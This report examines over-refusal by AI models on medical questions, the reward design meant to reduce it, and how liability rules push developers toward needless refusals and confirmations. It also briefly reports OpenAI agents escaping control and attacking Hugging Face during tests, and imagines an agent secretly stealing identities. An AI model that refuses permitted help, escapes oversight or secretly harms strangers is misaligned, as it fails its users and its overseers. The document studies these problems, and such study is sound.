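A grader can miss omissions even when asked to score them. Gemini found no omission harm in 477 of the 551 responses (87%) where Opus had found some. Gringras traces this to Gemini's rubric, which caps the score at 1 if the response offers at least one workable next step. Opus's refusal to the alprazolam patient met this condition because it suggested places to get help, such as an emergency department.

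Two physicians who used the same rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so a better AI grader would not fix the problem. But Opus may also have been too harsh. On seven responses that all of them graded, Opus's scores averaged 1.43, while the physicians' averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Whether Gemini overlooked real harm depends on whether a referral was enough for these patients, and we can't determine that from the graders' scores.

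### Reducing needless refusals

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to either comply or refuse based on the request. One of them, o3, fully answered a question about igniting a firework compound electrically, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

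OpenAI's new method, safe completions, scores the response instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose detailed ignition instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general advice about safe firework displays scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general advice.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, automated grading found that it gave slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious. The formula may contribute to these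 failures, since a response that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets a higher reward than the general advice about fireworks.

Safe completions may not eliminate defensive AI. The helpfulness score also rewards explained refusals and suggested alternatives, so a model could score well by referring patients to doctors they cannot reach. The tests concentrated on topics such as crime, hate speech and private data, so they provide little evidence about how models handle medical advice.

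In developers' own tests, models now rarely refuse harmless requests outright. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model refused 0.34% of harmless but sensitive requests on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, and none when tested without those instructions. However, without them it gave harmless responses to only 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. On the website, both models reached 99.5%.

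Strict grading may explain part of this effect. In one case the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's conservative grading flags many such responses as harmful, though someone who was going to inject anyway might have wanted that help.

Other researchers have also found few outright refusals of medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which covered nine languages, refusal rates ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.44% for GPT-4o. But *HealMed* counted a response as a refusal only if it contained no substantive information, so Opus's responses to the alprazolam patient would not have counted. A low refusal rate is also not always good. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in 1,600 answers to medical questions, even though some of the questions were potentially hazardous.

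Anthropic's rates also leave out the separate filters it places around its models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that filters screened every prompt to Fable 5 for topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and kept flagged prompts from reaching the model. Anthropic's own apps sent those prompts to an older model, while software developers who connected to Fable 5 directly received a refusal.

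The filters can make a model refuse far more often. Without them, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on five of eight sets of questions, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. The filters probably caused most of these refusals, although the study could not identify a single rule that explained them. Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 will block some harmless uses, because it wants a wider margin of safety for a more capable model. Such caution may protect third parties, so a refusal that frustrates a biology student is not necessarily a mistake.

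### Liability for saying too little

Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that withholding help does not even protect developers from lawsuits. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. But under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on compensation for harm, someone who starts to help must do so with reasonable care. They are liable if their carelessness increases the danger, or if the other person comes to harm by relying on them.

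Gringras cites a 1935 case in which a woman fell ill in a department store. Staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had owed her no medical care, but by moving her it had kept other people from noticing that she needed an ambulance. Similarly, a chatbot that tells someone with symptoms of a brain tumour that headaches are common may discourage them from seeing a doctor.

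If a court treats the chatbot as a product rather than a service, Gringras would argue that its design is defective. Such claims usually require proof that a safer design was possible, and Gringras argues that the developer has already built one, because the same system gives doctors fuller answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. Gringras also argues that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover text that a company's own AI writes.

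The argument is weakest where it relies on *IatroBench*. The matched questions were not identical, although Gringras writes that models respond differently to "identical symptoms". In a later run, Gemini 3 Pro gave the alprazolam patient a schedule in two of ten responses, so the pattern was not "deterministic", as Gringras claims. Giving patients the doctor's answer may not be safer either, since they cannot prescribe the drug or monitor themselves as a doctor would.

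The claim under section 323 also depends on false reassurance. Opus instead warned the alprazolam patient of the danger and urged them to get help, which should make them more likely to see a doctor. Gringras accepts that people are liable only for the services they chose to perform, so a developer could reply that a model never took on the task of giving a schedule if it openly declined to do so. The *Garcia* ruling only let the case continue, without deciding whether the chatbot was defective.

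Even if courts accepted the argument, developers might not respond by giving patients fuller answers. Section 323 applies only to someone who has started to help, so a developer could avoid this liability by having its model refuse all health questions, as early chatbots did, according to Gringras.

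## Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours as incentives for caution

A company's response to the threat of lawsuits depends partly on when the law makes it pay. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. As Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), negligence is the more common rule, while strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

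According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American product liability has drifted towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings, although lawyers call it strict. For example, someone who blames a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

### Choosing a level of care

Suppose a product can cause an accident that costs the victim 100. The producer can spend 0, 3 or 6 on care for each unit it sells. Everyone is risk-neutral, and victims can do nothing to protect themselves.

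| | No care | Middle care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of an accident | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Care plus expected harm | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Producer's cost under strict liability | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Producer's cost under negligence, if the standard is middle care | 10 | 3 | 6 |

Middle care has the lowest total cost. Moving from no care to middle care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 6, but moving on to high care, which makes the safest product, costs another 3 and reduces expected harm by only 2 more.

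With no liability, a producer that harms only strangers would take no care. Under strict liability, it bears all the costs in the example, so it picks the level of care with the lowest total cost. A clear negligence standard leads to the same choice, but because middle care already frees the producer from liability, so it would gain nothing by spending 6 instead.

Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a person is negligent if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it should prevent. Shavell (2002) argues in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that courts set standards roughly as if minimising total cost, although judges mostly reason from ordinary ideas of fairness.

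Under strict liability, a court needs to know only what harm the defendant caused. Under negligence, it also needs to know how much care the defendant took, how burdensome more care would have been and how well it would have worked. Courts therefore don't include in the negligence standard kinds of care that they cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Strict liability still gives the driver a reason to check it, because the driver is liable for any harm that results.

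But strict liability works only if victims claim. If only one in four did, the producer's expected costs would be 2.5, 4 and 6.5, and it would take no care. Courts could correct this by making the producer pay 400 for each accident that led to a claim.

### How much the producer sells

The two rules lead to the same care but different prices, as Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose each unit costs 10 to make and competition keeps the price equal to the producer's costs. Under strict liability the price is 17, which covers production, middle care and expected payments to victims. Under negligence it is 13, because a careful producer pays victims nothing.

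A customer who values the product at 15 will buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. If the victims are strangers, that sale does more harm than good, since the unit costs 17 once the harm is included. Under negligence, sellers therefore produce carefully but make too many units. In one of Shavell's examples, taxi drivers drive carefully but charge fares that leave out the harm to pedestrians, so they carry too many passengers. This excess matters little for an activity that is nearly harmless when done carefully, such as mowing a lawn, but a lot for one that is still dangerous, such as blasting.

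Customers who are the possible victims may account for the expected harm of 4 that the price leaves out. If they know the chance of an accident is 4%, they will treat the price of 13 as a full price of 17. If they think the chance is 2%, they will treat it as 15 and buy too much. Strict liability avoids this mistake because the price already includes the expected harm.

If customers could see how risky each producer's product was, liability would be unnecessary. The full price would be 20 with no care, 17 with middle care and 18 with high care, so customers would choose a producer that took middle care. But customers often know only an industry's average risk. If diners cannot tell which restaurants clean their kitchens more thoroughly, a restaurant cannot charge more for doing so, and without liability it would have no reason to take the extra care.

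### When the standard is uncertain

Now suppose the producer doesn't know what standard a court will apply. It expects a court to find it negligent every time if it takes no care, 80% of the time if it takes middle care and never if it takes high care. Middle care then costs it 3 plus 80% of the expected harm of 4, or 6.2. High care costs 6, so the producer chooses high care, and the total cost rises from 7 to 8.

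The producer is now more careful than it would be under strict liability, even though it pays for fewer accidents. Moving from middle to high care reduces expected harm by only 2, but it reduces the producer's expected payments by 3.2, because it also removes any chance that a court will find negligence. A doctor who is unsure which tests a court will expect may reason the same way.

Uncertainty can have the opposite effect. Suppose courts would find the producer negligent 40% of the time if it took no care, 30% if it took middle care and 20% if it took high care. Its costs would then be 4, 4.2 and 6.4. It would take no care, because it would often escape liability anyway and care would hardly improve its chances.

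Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, put these two effects into one expression. Let L be the expected harm and F the probability that a court will find the producer liable, both measured at the level of risk that is best for society. L′ and F′ are the rates at which they rise if the producer takes slightly more risk. The producer's gain from taking slightly more risk than is best is then

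(1 − F)L′ − F′L

The first term is the part of the extra harm that the producer expects not to pay for. The second is the greater chance of having to pay for all the harm, including harm that would have happened anyway. If the second term is larger, the producer will be too cautious. This can happen even when courts are equally likely to set the standard too high or too low. Calfee and Craswell also show that a producer that dislikes risk has an even stronger reason to take too much care.

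Raising damages, the usual remedy when injurers sometimes escape liability, can make things worse here. If a court raised damages to 125 to offset the 20% chance that a producer with middle care pays nothing, the cost of middle care would rise from 6.2 to 7, while high care would still cost 6. Lowering damages to 60 would work better, because middle care would then cost about 4.9, compared with 6 for either alternative.

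A court could also make the producer pay only for the harm that the missing care would have prevented. If the standard turned out to be high care, a producer that had taken middle care would owe 2 on average instead of 4. Middle care would then cost it 4.6, so it would no longer choose high care. In Calfee and Craswell's model, uncertainty can never cause excessive care under this rule, though it can still cause too little. But after a single accident, it may be impossible to tell whether more care would have prevented it.

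### Producers that cannot pay

Suppose a strictly liable producer is judgment-proof, with assets of 30. An accident can cost it only 30, so its expected costs are 3 with no care, 4.2 with middle care and 6.6 with high care. It therefore takes no care and, like the owners of an indebted firm, leaves the rest of the loss to others. Raising damages from 100 to 1,000 would not change its choice.

The price also understates the true cost. The producer charges 13, which covers 10 for production and 3 for expected payments, but the true cost is 20. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The company's limited assets may affect whether it builds the plant as well as how carefully it runs it.

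Negligence can make a producer take care even when its assets are too small for strict liability to do so. Under strict liability, the producer in the example needs assets above 50 before it will take middle care. Under a clear negligence standard it needs only 30, because middle care removes its liability completely. A producer with assets of 40 would therefore take middle care under negligence but not under strict liability.

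Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability can lead to more care than a negligence rule if care costs money. A strictly liable producer may lose its remaining assets to a victim anyway, so spending some of them on care costs it less than the amount spent. The effect is small in this example, lowering the assets needed under strict liability from 50 to 48.

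The law could ban producers with few assets, but this would also exclude some useful ones. If customers value a product at 25 and its full cost is 20 even when the producer takes no care, banning the producer wastes 5. Courts can instead hold a richer party liable if it has some control over the producer, as a large contractor may have over a small subcontractor. The law could also require the producer to buy insurance.

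### What insurance changes

Whether liability insurance weakens the incentive to take care depends on what the insurer, who pays for the accident, can observe, as Shavell recognised in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982). Suppose a strictly liable producer buys full cover at a fair price. If the insurer can observe care, it will charge 10, 4 or 2, depending on the level of care. The producer's total costs are then 10, 7 and 8, the same as without insurance, so it chooses middle care.

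If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium is the same whatever the producer does. A fully insured producer will spend nothing on care, and the insurer, expecting this, will charge 10. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. One remedy is to leave part of each loss with the producer. If the policy pays 40 and the producer pays the other 60, its expected costs apart from the premium are 6 with no care, 5.4 with middle care and 7.2 with high care. The producer therefore takes middle care again, but it bears some risk.

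Producers with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. The producer with assets of 30 expects to lose only 3 without it, but would spend 7 on full cover and middle care. Most of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

Shavell explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that compulsory insurance solves this problem if insurers can observe care, but can backfire if they cannot. A producer with assets of 60 would take middle care without insurance, because its expected costs would be 5.4 instead of 6. If it had to buy full cover from an insurer that could not observe its care, it would take none. The producer with assets of 30 would take no care either way, but the premium would raise its price from 13 to 20, so it would sell less and cause fewer accidents.

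Insurance does not remove the excessive caution that an uncertain standard causes. An insurer that could observe care would charge 3.2 for middle care and nothing for high care, so the producer's total cost would still be 6.2 with middle care and 6 with high care. Insurance would, however, remove any extra caution that comes from the producer's risk aversion.

Insurers can also do more than set premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases where insurers enforced safety codes, inspected companies and paid for safety research. In other cases, they charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most when catastrophes strike people other than a company's customers, because customers can put little pressure on the company over such risks.

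Trout recommends requiring the companies that develop the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. Trout is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may gain from wider use of insurance. However, Trout does not assume that insurance always helps, and warns that a broad mandate that demanded little of insurers would be a worse choice.

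### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets conditions the law states in advance. Companies have good reason to want one when the legal standard is vague. Baker and Raskolnikov write in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large companies will even accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

Whether a safe harbour helps anyone else depends on its conditions. Suppose the producer facing the uncertain standard can gain complete protection by filling in a checklist that costs 1 and prevents no accidents. It will fill in the checklist and stop taking care. Adding the 10 in expected harm brings the total cost to 11, which is more than the 8 that resulted from excessive caution and the 10 that would result from having no liability.

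If the safe harbour instead requires middle care, the producer spends 3 and the total cost falls to 7. This safe harbour works like a clear negligence standard. Both safe harbours make the producer less cautious than the uncertain standard did, so a fall in defensive behaviour does not show that a safe harbour is good.

The cost of proving compliance also matters. If the producer must pay an auditor to confirm that it took middle care, it will accept the safe harbour if the audit costs less than 3, because high care would cost it 6. But society gains only if the audit costs less than 1. If the audit costs 2, the producer saves 1, but the total cost rises from 8 to 9. Lawmakers therefore cannot judge a safe harbour by how many companies use it.

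Even a well-designed safe harbour can become outdated. Suppose someone invents a further precaution that costs 1 and reduces the chance of an accident from 4% to 2%. A strictly liable producer would adopt it because it saves 2 in expected damages. A producer already fully protected by the safe harbour would gain nothing from it until the safe harbour's conditions changed.

A safe harbour can also reward a company for finding its own faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes schemes that reduce penalties or grant immunity to organisations that discover violations through systematic audits, report them promptly and correct them. Some serious violations and cases of bad faith do not qualify. Without such protection, a company may avoid looking for problems because what it finds could be used as evidence against it. These schemes are harder to satisfy with a useless checklist because the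 company has to correct what it finds, but they still depend on how thorough the audit is.

### Benefits the producer does not capture

So far, care has cost only money, which the producer has paid. But a producer can also reduce accidents by making its product do less, and then users lose something too. Shavell's conclusion that strict liability leads to the right choices assumes that the injurer enjoys the benefits of the activity. A producer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may be too cautious.

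Suppose middle care also costs users 4 in lost benefits, and high care costs them 8. The users are the possible victims as well.

| | No care | Middle care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plus expected harm | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Benefits that users lose | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Total cost | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Producer's cost if it bears none of the users' loss | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Producer's cost if it bears half | 10 | 9 | 12 |
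| Producer's cost if it bears 80% | 10 | 10.2 | 14.4 |

Taking no care is now best, because middle care costs 7 in total and prevents only 6 in harm. But a strictly liable producer that ignores the users' loss still chooses middle care. The product is then timid, since informed users would rather accept the risk. This happens even though the damages are calculated correctly, because the producer pays for the harm from a bolder product without receiving what that product is worth.

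Prices and competition do return some of the benefits to the producer. A producer can charge more for a more useful product, and users can leave if the product becomes too cautious. In the example, the producer makes the right choice once it bears more than three-quarters of the users' loss. It may bear nearly all of that loss if users notice everything they are missing and rivals compete for them, but very little if users never learn what the product could have done. Benefits to people who are not customers are even less likely to affect the price.

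Negligence could avoid the problem if courts counted the users' loss as part of the cost of care. Middle care would then cost more than the harm it prevented, so a court would not require it. But courts may overlook this loss because they hear from the injured person and not from the users who would miss the benefits. If a court counted only the producer's spending, it would still require middle care, and the producer would be as timid as under strict liability.

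The same gap between what a producer does and what it earns can also lead to too little safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice. In the main version of the model, the agencies bear the cost of such mistakes and the supplier does not. The supplier can still negotiate higher fees by making its model safer, but it may invest too little because the fees don't fully reflect what the extra safety is worth. If an improvement saved the agencies 10 and raised the fees they pay by 6, the supplier would make it only if it cost less than 6.

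Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because an agency that lowers its own accident costs can take business from its rivals.

Tsoy's model supports the claim that suppliers receive part of a product's value through its price, but it cannot show whether they receive enough to prevent excessive caution. It assumes that spending more on safety never makes the language model less useful, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The one way users could lose a useful product in the model is through a strict legal minimum level of safety. A legal minimum increases investment, but a strict one also reduces profits and may drive the supplier out of the market.

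## Liability law and the caution AI developers build in

AI developers in the United States often don't know which liability rule applies to them, whereas the producer in the previous section usually did. Courts have decided few cases about general-purpose AI, and lawmakers are still arguing about what the rules should be.

### The law in December 2026

Negligence is the only kind of American tort liability (the legal duty to compensate people for harm) that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer may have to pay if it carelessly releases a model that injures someone or damages property. But negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so if an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, the customer may have no claim against anyone.

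Product liability could close part of this gap, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the chatbot case mentioned earlier, and in four related cases agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that most viable tort claims settle before judgment, which slows the development of the law.

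State legislatures have answered some narrower questions. California no longer accepts an AI system's autonomy as a defence, and it lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California and New York also require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety plans and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would classify these models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

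In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security tests in July. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on negligence or product liability. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

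California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of the 80 or so times OpenAI lost control of its agents, the penalties would total only about $400,000. But it might count many more, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter far more to OpenAI.

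Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would let people sue AI developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous products. It prescribes no safety measures, so developers would have to work out their own under the threat of lawsuits. States could still pass stronger laws.

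Another bill, the RISE Act, would instead protect developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. In the copy at Congress.wiki, this protection covers errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. Developers would still be liable for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products subject to strict liability, though an injured person still has to show a defect. But the EU withdrew a separate directive that would have presumed fault by AI operators in a wide range of cases.

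### Strict liability and its critics

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that developers should be strictly liable for some harm that their systems cause. Regulators have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible rules, but experts disagree widely. Liability doesn't require this agreement, because a developer pays according to the harm that actually occurs.

Weil also expects courts to apply negligence too narrowly. After a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been safer. Weil thinks courts in AI cases will similarly ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all.

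On this view, strict liability matters most for people who never chose to deal with the developer, because they can't switch to a competitor after a bad experience as users can. If a user told an AI agent to start a profitable business and it secretly stole strangers' identities, current Rhode Island law would require the victims to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make the developer liable for conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended it or could have foreseen it.

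Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. A drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, even if it makes the drug carefully. Jurors hear only that a defendant must act as a reasonably careful person would, so they seem unlikely to excuse a developer just because nobody could have predicted exactly how its model would misbehave.

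Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability would make developers too cautious about useful abilities that a few people misuse. For example, an AI tutor might teach programming so well that one student in 10,000 learns to break into other people's accounts and steals $50,000, an average harm of $5 per student. If each student gains $100 from the tutor and the developer earns $4 per student, a developer liable for all the harm would lose $1 per student and withdraw a product that does 20 times as much good as harm. A court applying a negligence standard could consider the benefits and find that releasing the tutor was reasonable.

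This objection is strong against liability for every misuse, but weaker against a rule like SB 358, which concerns wrongful conduct by the AI system itself. Weil also thinks people exaggerate the risk that liability will discourage innovation, because a technology as valuable as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for the harm it causes. That may be true of AI as a whole, but a developer could remain profitable while removing the features that benefit others most.

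### Catastrophes that a developer cannot pay for

Both sides worry about disasters that would cost more than a developer owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion in harm, and the developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. The table shows costs in millions of dollars, and its last two columns are calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures.

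| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Comprehensive measures are best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses basic ones because it can lose only its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives it a reason to do more, since good precautions may free it from liability. This works if courts require advanced measures, because the developer would rather spend 50 to avoid all liability than face a cost of 60 with basic measures. But if courts require comprehensive measures, escaping liability would cost 200, so the developer would choose basic measures and risk bankruptcy, and the stricter standard would produce less safety.

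In other work, Weil proposes making developers pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable catastrophes. Suppose a release has a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion more harm than the developer could pay for, and a 1% chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. The expected unpaid harm is $100 million, so adding $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident would charge the developer for it before any catastrophe. This fails if no smaller accident comes first or if the developer can't afford the extra damages.

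Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should supplement regulation, not replace it. A regulator could require comprehensive measures before release, regardless of the developer's assets. They also warn that liability's effect depends on each company's own estimate of the danger. The companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the risk, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that doesn't expect an accident.

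### Records that can be used in court

Negligence liability can also discourage a developer from finding out how dangerous its model is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause 100 in harm. A test costing 1 would reveal the flaw, and a repair costing 20 would prevent 80 of the harm. Testing reduces the average total cost from 10 to 5. But suppose a court would find a developer negligent only 20% of the time if it didn't know of the flaw, and always if a test report showed that it did. The developer then expects to pay 2 if it doesn't test and 5 if it does, so it avoids the test.

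Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, or make them count as evidence that a developer was careful. Strict liability would also remove the problem in this example, because an ignorant developer would pay 10 on average. But even a strictly liable developer might hide its findings if they would help victims trace the harm to its model. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to the liability rules can fully remove this limit of tort law, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate their risks.

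California's complaint alleges behaviour of this kind, claiming that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all of its incidents. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has published detailed technical and independent reports. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that fear of liability was the cause, because a company might withhold such details for security reasons or to protect its reputation.

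### Protection in return for meeting standards

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, fears that lawsuits could halt much of the progress that software brings. American software companies have long avoided most liability by selling their products "as is", under contracts that customers can't negotiate. Ball thinks courts may soon stop accepting these contracts for AI, and that developers would be unwise to rely on them.

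Ball suggests two compromises. Developers could submit to a central regulator in return for full or partial protection from lawsuits. The regulator could be a government agency or a private body like FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. Alternatively, companies or a standards body could set out best practices, and any developer that followed them would have a safe harbour. A startup with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on insurance.

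Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a similar exchange, in which developers get immunity for accepting outside audits and disclosing their practices. This could reduce the problem with records, because honest disclosure would no longer help a plaintiff. But like any safe harbour, it could become outdated, and van der Merwe and colleagues consider this a particular danger while AI safety is still poorly understood.

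In the long term, Ball would prefer to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use. A developer might promise to cover most losses for a florist but offer a hospital much less. A reader of the essay objects that bystanders never sign these contracts. Ball suggests that the contracts could compensate third parties, but a developer and its customer have little reason to be generous to someone outside the negotiation. Ball accepts that contracts would not deal well with catastrophes, and that liability alone gives managers only a weak incentive to prevent them.

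### When a professional relies on a false answer

Users, as well as developers, can prevent harm from AI. A doctor can check an AI system's advice before acting on it, but may do so less carefully if someone else will pay for mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this problem. An expert chooses between a safe action and a risky one that benefits the expert but might harm a client. The AI system recommends one of the two actions. With probability ρ, the system is reliable and recommends the correct action. Otherwise, its recommendation is random.

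Suppose a risky operation is worth 10 to a doctor, but half of all patients would suffer harm of 30. Without further information, the doctor should choose the safe treatment. If ρ is 60% and the AI recommends the operation, there is a 40% chance that the recommendation is random and a 20% chance of harm. For simplicity, suppose the doctor can spend 1 on a check that always reveals a random recommendation. (In the model, checks sometimes fail.)

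| | Doctor's average gain without checking | Doctor's average gain with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor pays for harm | 4 | 5 |
| Developer pays for harm | 10 | 5 |

A doctor who pays for the harm will check whether the recommendation is random and, if it is, choose the safe treatment. If the developer pays instead, the doctor has no reason to check and operates. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable gives them the right incentives to check and to choose between the actions.

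But this gives the developer too little reason to improve its system, because the expert can't observe how much the developer has invested in accuracy. If the developer is liable and raises ρ from 60% to 80%, the chance of harm after a recommendation to operate falls from 20% to 10%, and the developer's expected payment falls from 6 to 3. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that experts should be liable only when their checking is essential, and that developer liability becomes a better choice as AI becomes more accurate.

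Greater accuracy can also do harm in the model if experts stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. If experts become better at checking, the developer may invest less in accuracy. Making developers liable can even lead experts to take too few risks. An expert who cares about their reputation may avoid an AI system because they know they won't bother to check it and a bad result would still embarrass them.

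The RISE Act would move responsibility towards the professional, which makes sense in this model if professionals are good at catching errors but wouldn't otherwise look for them. However, the model assumes that the AI always gives a recommendation and that the developer can reduce harm only by making the system more accurate. A real developer could instead make its system hedge or refuse, which may be much cheaper, so the model can't predict whether liability would lead to better answers or fewer answers.

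### How legal risk could change a caution setting

The best way for a developer to reduce its risk of lawsuits may not be the best for its users. For example, a developer could make an AI agent ask for confirmation before every purchase. Suppose 1% of purchases go wrong, at a cost of $20 each, and asking prevents half of these errors. If each confirmation takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, the user gives up that time to prevent an average of only 10 cents in losses per purchase.

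If the developer is liable for these errors, it expects to pay 20 cents per purchase. If the user's approval would shift responsibility for any remaining errors to the user, asking would save the developer the whole 20 cents and take up only the user's time. The developer would then add the confirmation, much as a doctor orders a needless scan that an insurer pays for. This assumes that courts would excuse the developer because the user approved the purchase, but they might not if the user had no real chance to notice the error.

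Disclaimers could work similarly, since a warning can help defend a developer against a claim that it failed to warn users, even if hardly anyone reads it. A developer could also refuse certain requests or keep its product out of hospitals and law firms to prevent the most expensive mistakes. These measures might protect some users and frustrate others.

Contract terms let a developer reduce its own risk without changing the product. If users agree to bear the losses, the developer has less reason to make its AI agent cautious and may make it reckless. Under the AI LEAD Act, terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability would be unenforceable. Developers would then have a stronger reason to make their systems safer, but also to add needless confirmations and refusals.

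### Evidence that developers respond

Some developers have changed their products soon after being sued. Parents of a boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the following month. In November 2025, while several families' lawsuits were pending, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Fear of liability may explain these changes, but regulators and journalists were also pressing the companies. Judging whether the restrictions were excessive would require knowing how much the excluded teenagers had gained from the chatbots as well as how much harm they had suffered.

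The changes after the Hugging Face attack are weaker evidence. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Neither the lawsuit nor California's investigation, which was announced in September, can have prompted these measures, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble. The measures also made OpenAI's own research more cautious, but not necessarily its products.

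Developers often give reasons other than liability for restricting how people use their models. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's explanation that without safeguards people could misuse Claude Fable 5 to cause serious damage, especially in cybersecurity. OpenAI asks people to verify their identity before using some models for high-risk security work. Both policies would also reduce the risk of lawsuits, but a company that cared only about preventing harm might adopt them too.

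Legal risk can also lead a company to take on more responsibility. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that the promise encourages customers to use the software and commits Microsoft to preventing infringement, so it may have made customers bolder and given Microsoft a reason to be more careful.

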